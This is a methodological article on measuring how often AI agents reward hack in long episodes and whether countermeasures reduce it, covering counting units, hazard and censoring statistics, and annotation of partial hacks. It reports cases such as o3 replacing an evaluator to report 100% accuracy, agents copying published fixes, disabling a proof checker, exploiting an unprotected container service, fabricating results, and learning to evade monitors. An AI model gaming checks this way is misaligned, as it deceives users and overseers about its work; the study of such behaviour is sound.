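# Measuring how often AI agents reward hack in long episodes, and whether a countermeasure reduces it

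## What a countermeasure study measures, and why long episodes make it hard

An AI system reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to represent. Developers train and test models on proxies because what they want is hard to score directly. For example, they use passing unit tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes reward hacking to this gap between the measure and the aim.

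A countermeasure is any change to training, prompt or environment meant to make an agent reward hack less. To find out whether one works, researchers count how often the same agent hacks with and without it. This counting is easy when a task takes a model a few seconds, but becomes hard when a single attempt runs for hours and thousands of actions.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests new AI models, describes an example of the behaviour a countermeasure study counts. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to solve programming-contest problems. A piece of code called the evaluator was supposed to run each answer and report whether it worked. o3 wrote a script that replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success. The script then submitted a trivial program for each problem and printed an accuracy of 100%.

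METR was testing o3, not training it, so the model gained no reward by cheating. METR still calls this reward hacking, as most researchers now do, on the view that the model probably learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward.

Reward hacking can be defined more exactly for very simple tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine some numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

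This definition can be applied without reading any code, however the model cheated. In the experiments, it catches both a model that rewrote the test so that it always passed and another that changed the target to a number it could reach. It misses a model that tries to cheat and fails, because the proxy reward is then 0. It also needs a true reward that a computer can calculate easily. Khalifa and colleagues point out that, in the environments where developers train their leading agents, the true reward takes a lot of resources to obtain and depends on judgment.

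### Episodes, steps and transcripts

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program shows the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as a shell command. The program carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite built around small machine-learning problems. In it, the agent edits a file of Python code, has a fixed evaluator score the predictions, logs the result and repeats these steps until its time runs out.

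Each action is a step. An episode is one agent's complete attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final submission. Researchers also call it a run, a rollout or a trajectory, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. The transcript is the written record of the agent's messages and actions, what it saw in return, and, where available, its reasoning.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, put this in symbols. An episode of T steps is a sequence

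τ = (s₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

where s₀ is the task and the starting environment, and each step adds some reasoning r, an action a and an observation o. The reward is R = V(env_T), a score that a verifier V computes from the environment as the agent leaves it. So R depends on the final state alone, while honesty is a property of the whole sequence. Two episodes can end with the same score when only one of them earned it. Someone, or something, therefore has to examine the transcript. A language model that does this job, reading a transcript and saying whether it contains a hack, is a judge.

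The simplest summary of many episodes is the episode hack rate, the share of episodes that contain at least one hack. It is a rate because agents are inconsistent. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is why Anthropic recommends several attempts per task. Prasad and colleagues also saw agents take a shortcut in some episodes but not in others, on tasks with identical structure. A countermeasure study therefore tries to determine, from a limited number of episodes, whether the probability of a hack has changed.

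### Countermeasures that make a new model, and those that do not

Some countermeasures work through training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model for agentic work, reports that the model tended to reward hack in early experiments. Its developers used those cases to write training examples in which the model reviews its faulty reasoning and corrects it. Later, during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), they set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), another such report, describes removing confirmed hacks from the training data.

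Training of this kind produces a new model, so a study of it compares two models, which can differ by chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 reinforcement-learning runs on short coding tasks and recorded when each run's hack rate reached 50%. Runs with the same recipe, differing only in their random choices, reached that rate at different times. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to estimate the typical time in five others, they were off by 24% on average.

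A developer who trains one model with a countermeasure and one without it cannot easily tell the countermeasure's effect from random differences between the two training runs. Repeating the runs helps, but few developers could afford to do that with a large model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of whether training a model's character protects it against reward hacking, plots the average over repeated training runs, with a dot for each run.

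Changing the prompt leaves the model unchanged, so random variation in training can't explain a difference in hack rate. If the rate differs by more than chance allows, the prompt is the reason. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on the same kinds of task under two conditions that differed only in whether the prompt included a rule warning against leaked data and similar shortcuts. METR added four different instructions to the prompt of one task and ran o3 twenty times with each.

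Changes to the environment are harder to classify because their effect depends on whether they are made during or after training. The *MiMo-V2.6* developers found that agents assigned to repair a bug in a public software project would download the published fix and copy it. The developers deleted each project's later history from the environment, removed leftover files that gave the answer away, and cut off the network. If a tester does this to a finished model, the hack rate may fall a long way because the model has fewer ways to cheat, but the model is no less inclined to hack and may do so again in an environment without these changes. If a developer does it during training, as the *MiMo-V2.6* developers did, the changes also affect the model itself, because it has fewer successful hacks to learn from.

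Real training runs usually combine several of these measures. Comparing the combination with no measures can show that hacking fell, but not which measures caused the drop.

### Why short tasks are easy

Most of what researchers know about reward hacking comes from small tasks, for practical reasons. The environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and two known exploits. A program can end itself before any test runs, or it can detect the test inputs and return the expected outputs. A reader who knows both exploits can check an answer in about a minute.

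Checking by hand on a useful scale is therefore realistic. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers drew 400 submissions at random from those that an automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and inspected every one. All 400 were hacks. (This tests the rule for false alarms. A sample of the submissions it had cleared would be needed to find out what it missed.)

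Short episodes also take little compute. Deng and colleagues ran more than 19.3 million episodes in about 9,000 hours of GPU time, which is less than two seconds per episode, including training. A study can therefore run enough episodes that it doesn't need subtle statistics. If a countermeasure cuts the hack rate from 10% to 5%, then 10,000 episodes on each side will show roughly 1,000 hacks against 500, a gap too large to be due to chance.

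### What changes when episodes are long

Long episodes are expensive to run and slow to read. In *SWE-Marathon*, a software benchmark by Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), an episode uses 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) on average, and a single episode can cost hundreds of dollars. Most of those tokens are earlier material that the program feeds back to the model at every step, so the token count is a better guide to what an episode costs than to how much there is to read.

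HackBench gives a better idea of how much reading is involved. It is a collection of 169 transcripts of AI research work that Li and colleagues assembled to test judges. Every transcript contains a hack, which the researchers planted in most cases. The median transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of hacked commands is one. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, a transcript of that length would take about twelve hours to read, although people don't read terminal output at the same pace as a novel.

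The one command is also unlikely to stand out. A hack in a long episode may be spread across several widely separated actions that each look like ordinary progress. Whether the agent has cheated can depend on what the task was for. METR found some hacks easy to recognise because the model described its strategy, but recognising others required knowing the task and reading the code carefully.

### A study with 100 episodes on each side

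Suppose a developer has two models that differ only in that one was trained with a countermeasure. Each model attempts the same 20 tasks five times, which gives 100 episodes per arm (side of the comparison). Desai and colleagues ran the same number for each agent in their benchmark. Suppose the true episode hack rate is 10% in the arm without the countermeasure and 5% in the arm with it. The true rate is the rate that an infallible reader would find over an unlimited number of attempts at these tasks.

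In this example, the countermeasure halves the rate of reward hacking, but the researchers don't know that. They have 200 transcripts, of which about fifteen contain a hack. If the split reflects the true rates, ten of those are in the arm without the countermeasure and five are in the arm with it. If the transcripts are as long as the median one in HackBench, reading them all would take one person some 2,400 hours, more than a working year. The conclusions the study can support depend on four choices: the unit it counts, its rule for partial and doubtful hacks, the source of its labels, and the number of episodes.

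The choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose each of the ten hacked episodes without the countermeasure contains one hacked step. Four of the five hacked episodes with the countermeasure also contain one, but in the fifth the agent tries the same exploit forty times. Hacking then falls from 10 to 5 when counted by episode, but rises from 10 to 44 when counted by step. Counting each distinct exploit once per episode also gives 10 and 5, but the second total would be 44 if the agent had tried forty different exploits.

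Published rules differ on episodes that are neither clearly honest nor clearly hacked. *MiMo-V2.6* includes among its examples of reward hacking an agent that only listed the newer versions of a program, because this is a first step towards copying the fix. Prasad and colleagues were more lenient on one of their tasks, where judges were told not to count reading the test answers as a hack if the submitted solution did not exploit them. Both positions are reasonable, but they can lead to different results. If three more episodes in the countermeasure arm contain only a bit of probing, the count under the strict rule is 10 hacked episodes without the countermeasure and 8 with it, while under the lenient rule it is 10 and 5.

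Labels can come from people, model judges or code that detects hacks. Anthropic describes the general trade-offs in grading agents. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails on cases its author did not foresee. Model judges can handle open-ended material, but they need to be calibrated against human graders. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

The labels in a countermeasure study may also be less accurate in one arm than in the other. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking also teaches it to hack in ways the monitor does not catch. If the researchers use a similar monitor to label their 200 transcripts, the number of hacks counted in the countermeasure arm will fall by more than the actual number.

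Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 tasks are a good start early in an agent's development, when each change tends to have a large, obvious effect. Halving a 10% hacking rate is a subtler change, with only five fewer hacked episodes in every hundred. Running more episodes would help, but each can cost up to hundreds of dollars, and the choice of tasks matters because hacking can depend heavily on the task. In METR's tests of an early version of o3, the model hacked in 0.7% of episodes across one large suite of tasks, but in every episode of one task from another suite. A sixth attempt at a task like that adds almost no information to the first five. A new task might add more, but someone has to build it.

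However many episodes the developer runs, they all come from the same two models. The developer can use them to determine how often those two models hack on these tasks, but would need another training run to find out whether the countermeasure would have the same effect again.

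## Statistical theory of the unit: counting by episode, by step or by hack

Counts of hacked episodes, hacked steps and distinct hacks measure different things, so the choice of unit should depend on what the researchers want to know. Once they have labelled a set of transcripts, counting by all three units takes almost no extra work, and they may be tempted to report whichever makes the countermeasure look best.

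### The measures and their formulas

Suppose one arm of a study has n episodes. Episode i lasts Tᵢ steps, of which Xᵢ are hacked. It contains Kᵢ hack instances, where retries of the same exploit count as one instance. Yᵢ is 1 if the episode contains any hack and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Episode hack rate | ΣYᵢ / n | The chance that an attempt at a task contains a hack |
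| Step rate | ΣXᵢ / ΣTᵢ | The share of the agent's actions that are hacks |
| Hack instances per episode | ΣKᵢ / n | The average number of different exploits in an attempt |
| Hazard at step t | d(t) / r(t) | The chance that an agent with a clean record so far hacks at step t |
| Rate per opportunity | ΣEᵢ / ΣOᵢ | The chance that the agent exploits a flaw it meets |

In the hazard formula, r(t) is the number of episodes that reach step t without a hack, and d(t) is the number of those in which the agent hacks at that step. In the last row, Oᵢ is the number of exploitable flaws the agent met in episode i, and Eᵢ is the number it exploited.

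A user who receives finished work mostly cares about the episode hack rate, because one hack can make the work worthless. Someone running a monitor that checks each command before it executes cares more about the step rate, which determines how often the monitor should raise an alarm. The number of hack instances per episode shows how varied the cheating is, and the hazard shows when it begins.

Measuring hacks per opportunity separates an agent's inclination to hack from its chances to do so. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. The correct labels were available online, so each agent had the same opportunity to hack. One agent built a program that matched the records, another downloaded the labels and copied them, and both received full reward.

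This measure matters most when the countermeasure is a change to the environment. Suppose agents meet 200 flaws in the arm without the countermeasure and exploit 10 of them. The developer then repairs most of the flaws, so that agents in the other arm meet only 50, and they exploit 5. The number of hacks has halved, but the rate per opportunity has doubled from 5% to 10%. (The agent may be no more willing to hack than before, if the remaining flaws are the most tempting ones.)

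### How episode length drives the episode hack rate

Suppose an agent has the same small probability h of starting to hack at every step. It gets through one step without hacking with probability 1 − h, through two steps with probability (1 − h)², and through an episode of T steps with probability (1 − h)^T. The episode hack rate is whatever remains:

P(at least one hack) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

When hT is small, an episode's chance of containing a hack is close to hT, so doubling the episode's length roughly doubles that chance.

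If h is 0.0001, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hacking at each step. In a short task of 20 steps, the episode hack rate is 0.2%. At 264 steps, the median length in the HackBench transcripts, it is 2.6%. At 2,347 steps, which Desai and colleagues give as the median for their benchmark, it is 21%. The rate rises about a hundredfold from the shortest tasks to the longest only because the episodes have more steps, so the increase doesn't show that the agent is more dishonest on long tasks.

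Comparing two agents by episode rate can even rank them in the wrong order when their tasks differ in length. Suppose one agent hacks in 10% of episodes that last 264 steps, and another hacks in 20% of episodes that last 2,347 steps. Solving the formula for h gives about 0.0004 for the first agent and about 0.0001 for the second, so the first is about four times as likely to start hacking at any given step, even though its episode rate is half as high.

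The same arithmetic can make a useless countermeasure look effective. Suppose a warning in the prompt doesn't change the hazard but makes the agent give up halfway, after 1,173 steps instead of 2,347. The episode hack rate still falls from 21% to 11%. This side effect is plausible because agents sometimes give up early even without a warning. Desai and colleagues attributed 40 of 526 failed episodes to premature termination. Episode length also depends on the program that runs the model. On Desai and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per episode with one program and 4.8 million with another. Both arms of a study therefore need the same program.

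The fall from 21% to 11% benefits users if the agent finishes the task properly in half the steps, but they gain very little if it abandons the task. A study can distinguish these cases by reporting episode length and the share of tasks completed alongside the hack rate.

### Is the hazard constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the assumption of a constant hazard to AI agents' failures, not to hacking. Ord analysed METR's results on 170 tasks of varying length and proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The measured lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio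 of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord gave up this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Under this curve, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

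Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow. If tasks differ in difficulty, the agent fails the hard ones early, and the episodes still running are mostly attempts at easy ones. The average hazard then falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, fitted a Weibull curve to the results and obtained a shape of 0.53, although the true value within each task was 1.

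The same thing would happen with hacks. If half of the tasks in a study have no exploitable flaw and the agent has a constant hazard of 0.001 in the other half, the average hazard at the first step is 0.0005. By step 2,347 the agent has hacked in about 90% of the exploitable episodes, so most of the episodes still without a hack are ones in which it could not hack. The average hazard has fallen by more than 80%, to about 0.00009, although the agent's hazard in exploitable episodes has not changed.

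Repeated attempts at the same tasks help separate the two explanations. Zhao's result concerns failure, but the arithmetic also holds for first hacks. If the hazard within each task is constant, two attempts at a task of length T carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally hackable task of length 2T. So, averaged over many tasks, two short attempts should both be free of hacks as often as one long attempt. If both short attempts are free of hacks more often than the long one, the hazard rises during an episode, because the short attempts stop before the riskier late steps.

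This test assumes that the opening of a long task is like a short task, which may not be true. In four experiments, Zhao had two open models produce either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the steps both versions shared when the task was longer. Task length may affect hacking too. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games with planted exploits and found that most models hacked more as the games became harder. Longer tasks are often harder, so an agent's hazard on 264-step tasks is a poor basis for predicting its hack rate on 2,347-step tasks.

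Roth and colleagues also looked at when hacks occur. They had three models each complete 20 runs of ten Wordle games. Within a run, the model remembered earlier games, and the answer was hidden in a file. The models often played several games before they found and used the file, and once they had used it they almost always did so again. A constant hazard doesn't fit these results, because the risk of a first hack depended on what the agent had discovered, and the risk of another hack after the first was close to 1. Some of the repetition could be due to certain runs being more prone to hacking from the start, but the late first hacks suggest that discovery mattered.

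Two other studies are also evidence against a constant hazard. Zheng and colleagues found that the median first attempt came 60% of the way through an episode, whereas under a constant hazard the median first hack would come at or slightly before the midpoint. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that hacking rose sharply when chains of tasks became long enough to include a step whose result the agent could not check for itself.

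The formula with a single h is therefore useful for seeing what length does to a rate, but it is not a realistic model of an agent. If the hazard varies from step to step, the episode hack rate is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T),

and researchers can estimate a countermeasure's effect without assuming any particular shape for the sequence. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a suitable model to study a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. Adapted to a countermeasure study, it is

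log[hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))] = α(t) + βCᵢ,

where Cᵢ is 1 for episodes with the countermeasure and 0 for the others. The α terms follow the hazard up and down over the episode, and e^β is the factor by which the countermeasure multiplies the odds of a first hack at any step. No study will have enough hacks to estimate 2,347 separate values of α, so in practice the researchers would use one value for each block of a few hundred steps.

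### Episodes that a time limit cuts off

Long episodes often stop because time runs out. Desai and colleagues' benchmark has time limits of two to ten hours, and timeouts account for 165 of the 526 failures they classified. If an agent runs out of time at step 1,000 without having hacked, researchers know that it did not hack in those 1,000 steps but not whether it would have hacked later. Statisticians call such an episode censored.

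Suppose researchers want to know how often an agent hacks within 2,000 steps, and no agent finishes its task sooner. They run 100 episodes, and the agent hacks in 10 of them in the first 1,000 steps. A wall-clock limit then cuts off, or censors, 30 episodes without a hack. The other 60 continue, and the agent hacks in 6 of them before step 2,000. Dividing the 16 hacked episodes by 100 gives 16%, but this assumes the agent would not have hacked in any of the 30 censored episodes had they continued to step 2,000.

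The Kaplan–Meier method uses each episode only for as long as the researchers could observe it. The agent got through the first half without hacking in 90 of 100 episodes, and through the second half in 54 of the 60 still under observation, or 90% each time. The chance of getting through both halves is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the estimated hack rate is 19%.

Censoring can bias a comparison if it is more common in one arm. Suppose the countermeasure slows the agent, so that the clock stops 60 episodes instead of 30 after 1,000 steps. The agent again hacks in 10 episodes in the first half, and then in 3 of the remaining 30. The simple rate is 13%, against 16% without the countermeasure, so the countermeasure seems to have helped a little. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 19% in both arms.

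The method assumes that the agent would have hacked in the censored episodes about as often as it did in those that continued. The true rate could be lower or higher. An agent that runs out of time may have been stuck in a loop and might never have hacked. If it knows the deadline is near, it may hack because time is short. One of the agents in Thaman's study invented the performance figures for a machine-learning model and gave time constraints as its reason. Desai and colleagues did not tell their agents the time limit, which avoids this problem. Limiting steps instead of hours would also allow slow and fast agents the same number of steps.

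An episode that ends because the agent has finished its task without hacking stays in the denominator of the episode hack rate and counts as a non-hack. It is not censored, because it has no later steps in which the agent could have hacked. Researchers who treated it as censored would be estimating how often the agent would hack if it never finished a task. Medical statisticians face the same issue when patients die during a trial of a drug meant to keep them out of hospital, and they call death a competing risk.

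### An example in which the units disagree

In the earlier example, each arm has 100 episodes. One episode with the countermeasure contains forty tries at the same exploit, and every other hacked episode has one hacked step. Suppose also that every episode lasts 1,000 steps and that the first hack in a hacked episode comes at step 500 on average.

| | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
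|---|---|---|
| Episode hack rate | 10% | 5% |
| Hack instances per episode | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average hazard per step | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |
| Hacked steps | 10 | 44 |
| Step rate | 0.010% | 0.044% |

By three of the measures, the countermeasure halved reward hacking. By the step rate, it more than quadrupled it.

The increase also looks far too large to be due to chance, if one treats the steps as independent observations. The two arms have the same number of steps, so if the countermeasure made no difference, each of the 54 hacked steps would be equally likely to fall in either arm. A split as uneven as 44 to 10 would then occur only a few times in a million.

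But the steps are not independent. Forty of the 44 come from one episode, in which the agent decided to try something and then kept trying it. Such repetition is common in long episodes. Desai and colleagues recorded an agent that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With one of the programs they used to run models, 32% of all tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same episode. The 100,000 steps in each arm therefore contain much less information than 100,000 independent observations would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which related observations inflate the variance of an estimate.

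The researchers can avoid the error by calculating the uncertainty from the variation between episodes. The mean number of hacked steps per episode is 0.10 without the countermeasure and 0.44 with it, a difference of 0.34. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the 200 episode totals, is 0.40. Because the difference is smaller than its standard error, the step counts provide no real evidence that the countermeasure increased or reduced hacking.

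Real data can be almost as lopsided. One of the 169 HackBench transcripts contains 383 of the collection's 1,312 hacked commands. If a few such episodes happen to fall in one arm, they can determine the result of any comparison of total counts.

### A model for uneven counts

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently and at the same rate in every episode. Its variance equals its mean. In the countermeasure arm of the example, the mean number of hacked steps is 0.44 and the variance is 16, about 36 times as large. These counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

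The usual remedy is the negative binomial model. It gives each episode its own underlying rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, so that the agent hacks rarely in most episodes and often in a few. If μ is the mean count, the variance is

μ + φμ²,

where φ measures how much the underlying rates differ. When φ is 0, the model reduces to the Poisson. To estimate the effect of a countermeasure, researchers let the mean depend on the arm:

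log μᵢ = b₀ + b₁Cᵢ,

so that e^b₁ is the ratio of the mean count with the countermeasure to the mean count without it. Adding log Tᵢ to the right-hand side turns this into a ratio of rates per step.

In the example, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.44 predicts that about 64 of 100 episodes will contain no hacked steps. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and the observed variance predicts about 96, which is much closer to the actual 95.

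Hacks may cluster because the agent is more prone to hack in some episodes from the start, perhaps due to something it read early on, or because its first hack makes later ones more likely. Both can produce the same distribution of totals, so a good fit cannot distinguish them. With only five hacked episodes in an arm, the model's estimate of φ depends almost entirely on the most extreme one, and its confidence interval for the ratio is unreliable. Leaving out that episode shows whether the conclusion depends on it. In the example, this reduces the hacked steps in the countermeasure arm from 44 to 4.

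### First events and repeated events in medical trials

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether to count patients or events. Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* that trials have mostly measured the time to each patient's first event. In a chronic illness, this discards most of the data. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* describes a heart failure trial in which 1,022 patients were readmitted to hospital 3,016 times, one of them 27 times. An analysis of first events counts at most one readmission per patient, so it ignores at least 1,994 of the 3,016.

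Rogers and Pocock (2013), in *Statistical methodology for recurrent events*, consider first-event analysis suboptimal for heart failure because it ignores repeat admissions. They used data from major trials to compare methods that include these admissions, among them the Poisson and negative binomial models. They also accounted for death, which prevents further admissions and could therefore make a harmful treatment appear to reduce them. Similarly, an agent that stops early has fewer chances to hack.

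The two kinds of analysis can give different answers about the same treatment. *Interpreting the PISCES trial on fish oil in hemodialysis patients*, a 2026 commentary, cites a statin trial that found no effect on first events. According to the commentary, a later analysis of the same trial suggested that treated patients had fewer subsequent events, though without a clear effect on deaths. The same could happen with a countermeasure if, for example, a monitor warned the agent each time it caught a hack. The agent would get no warning before its first hack, so the episode hack rate might stay the same while the number of hacks per episode fell. A study that recorded only whether each episode contained a hack would miss this reduction.

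Counting every event makes a treatment's effect harder to interpret. *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* notes that an effect on first events is fairly easy to interpret because it reflects only the direct effect of the treatment. Later events also depend on the first. *Semi-parametric risk prediction models for recurrent cardiovascular events in the LIPID study* adds that repeated events in one person may be correlated, so methods that assume independence are often unsuitable.

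Randomisation no longer ensures a fair comparison if researchers then look only at the patients who had an event, or only at the episodes with a hack. In the example above, the agent took an average of 1 hacked step per hacked episode without the countermeasure and 8.8 with it. The countermeasure may have prevented the hacks that were easiest to prevent and left only the hardest in the comparison, so the increase does not show that it makes hacking agents more persistent.

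The case for counting every event is also stronger in medicine than it is for hacks. *Worsening heart failure–based hierarchical endpoints beyond HF hospitalization* gives the example of two patients who stay out of hospital equally long before their first admission but have different numbers of admissions afterward. The patient with more admissions is worse off. But an agent that edits a test file forty times has usually done no more damage than one that edits it once, because the first edit already made the submission worthless.

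### Choosing the primary outcome

Trials normally name one primary outcome in advance, which decides whether the treatment worked, and treat other measures as secondary. For most countermeasure trials, the best primary outcome is the episode hack rate within a fixed number of steps. It measures how likely a piece of work is to contain a hack, which is what a user wants to know. Each episode counts at most once, so one bizarre episode cannot dominate the rate. Labeling the transcripts is also easier, because labelers only have to determine whether the agent hacked, without counting the hacked steps or deciding whether two similar exploits are the same one. For the comparison to be fair, both arms need the same tasks and step limit, and episodes in which the agent gives up must stay in the analysis.

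The episode hack rate is a poor measure of a countermeasure's effect when hacking is very common. If the hazard is 0.002 per step, the agent hacks at least once in 99% of 2,347-step episodes, and a countermeasure that halves the hazard lowers the rate only to 90%. If a pilot study finds rates this high, the researchers could choose a lower step limit or make the hazard the primary outcome.

Otherwise the hazard is a good secondary outcome. It makes full use of censored episodes, and it can show that a countermeasure only delays hacking, a delay that would look like success in short episodes. Estimating the hazard requires identifying the step at which each first hack began, which can be difficult when the agent prepares an exploit long before using it.

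Hack instances per episode are worth reporting because agents can use several exploits in one attempt, as they did in 80 of the 314 hacked transcripts that Zheng and colleagues examined. If a countermeasure blocks one exploit but leaves another in use, the number of instances falls while the episode hack rate may not change. A negative binomial model suits these counts. The measure's weakness is that two careful readers may disagree about where one exploit ends and the next begins.

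The rate per opportunity would be the best measure of an agent's inclination to hack if researchers always knew how many opportunities it had. They know this when they plant the flaws themselves, as Roth and colleagues did, but in an ordinary software project nobody has a complete list of the flaws. A countermeasure may also make the agent explore less and encounter fewer flaws, so that agents in the two arms no longer face the same opportunities.

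The step rate is useful when each hacked step does separate harm, for example when an agent sends a false report to a different customer each time. It is the weakest of the five as a general measure of a countermeasure's success, because it is sensitive to repetition and depends on how the agent divides up its work. If an agent starts making ten small edits instead of one large one, its step rate will fall even if it hacks just as often.

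## Transcripts annotated by people: partial, failed and ambiguous hacks

Calculating the episode hack rate requires a yes-or-no label for every episode, but many hacks are incomplete. An agent may search for an answer file and not find it, or write an exploit and delete it an hour later. Researchers usually check model judges and automatic detectors against human labels, so the rules annotators follow in these cases affect nearly every kind of study.

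### The stages a hack can reach

| Stage | What the agent does | What an annotator has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Considered only | Describes an exploit but takes no step towards it | The agent's reasoning |
| Probed for | Looks for an opening, for example by searching for test answers | Commands and their output |
| Attempted and failed | Tries the exploit, which doesn't work | Commands and their output |
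| Abandoned or undone | Starts or finishes the exploit but leaves it out of the submission | Commands and the submitted files |
| Shipped and caught | Submits the exploit and earns no reward from it | Submitted files and the scorer's output |
| Shipped and rewarded | Submits the exploit and earns reward from it | Submitted files and the reward record |

Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks differ on whether to count an episode as hacking when the attempt fails, or when the model abandons an exploit and then solves the task honestly. METR used an even broader definition in its test of anti-cheating prompts, counting any episode in which the model described a plan to hack in its first reply.

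One episode can contain hacks at several stages. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The agent tried to edit stored build files and gave up. It then switched off part of the proof checker from within its own submission and received full reward. An annotator who labels episodes by the furthest stage reached would label this one "shipped and rewarded", and the abandoned attempt would not affect the episode hack rate.

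In another episode, an agent found that it had no permission to write to the folder where the scorer looked for answers. It discovered an unprotected service that managed the agent's container and used it to put a file in the folder. The scorer rejected the file, so the reward was zero. The researchers still counted this as a violation because their definition covers attempts.

An agent may also disclose or hide a hack at any of these stages. When o3 wrote a program that returned the scorer's precomputed answer, it explained the trick in a code comment, according to METR. A user who reads only the agent's final message would not see that comment, so annotators can record separately whether the final message names the exploit. A countermeasure that makes an agent disclose its hacks has some value even if the agent submits just as many, because the user then knows to reject the work.

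### How a countermeasure can change one stage and not another

Desai and colleagues sorted all 1,300 episodes of their benchmark into tiers. A language model judge assigned the labels, but human annotators could use the same scheme. The judge read each transcript, the submitted files and the scorer's output, and gave the episode a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the submission contains a deliberate bypass of the scorer. The judge had to go by what the code and commands did, not what the agent said about them.

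The agent attempted a hack in 179 episodes (13.8%). It shipped the hack in 132 of these (10.2% of all episodes), but none of the 132 earned reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. In the other 47, about a quarter of the 179, the agent did not ship the hack. Desai and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds, since the judge could not detect an exploit that left no trace.

The difference between two agents can depend heavily on which tier is counted. GPT-5.5 attempted a hack in 57 of 200 episodes and shipped one in 52, while Claude Opus 4.8 attempted a hack in 9 of 100 and shipped one in 1. GPT-5.5's rate was therefore about three times Claude Opus 4.8's for attempted hacks and 26 times for shipped hacks.

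A countermeasure could have a similarly uneven effect. Suppose an agent attempts a hack in 14 of 100 episodes, and in 10 of those 14 it ships the hack. The developer then adds an instruction to review all work before submitting it, and the agent removes the exploit in 6 of the 10. Shipped hacks fall from 10 to 4, which is much better for users, but the agent still attempts a hack in 14 episodes, so it is as inclined to cheat as before.

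If the scorer in this example catches every exploit, as the scorer did in Desai and colleagues' benchmark, neither arm has any rewarded hacks. A study that counted only rewarded hacks could then never detect a reduction. Rewarded hacks matter most during training, because training reinforces whatever earns reward.

Two studies can use the same tiers and still not be comparable. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults, borrows the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.85, but its upper tier covers agents that plan to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for example by restoring a service only temporarily. A temporary fix does not necessarily bypass the scorer, so Desai and colleagues' judge might have given the same behaviour a lower score.

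### The BenchShield protocol

Zheng and colleagues built a corpus of 456 human-labelled transcripts. They started from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and kept only transcripts with complete records, including the task files, the agent's actions and the scorer's output.

The person who contributed a transcript first proposed one of three labels: reward hacking, not reward hacking, or needs review. If there was hacking, they then divided it into separate instances. Retries through the same channel counted as one instance, while independent routes to the reward counted separately.

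Each instance's record lists the main weakness that the agent exploited, any further weaknesses in causal order, and the first visible condition that made the hack possible. It also gives the positions of five events: reconnaissance, preparation, the first attempt, the first success, and the point at which the hack affected the outcome. Three annotators then independently reviewed every record under the same specification, and the team adjudicated their disagreements.

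Showing annotators a proposed label saves time but may bias them towards it. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of hacking in code generation, avoided this in its audit by hiding the existing labels from the annotator.

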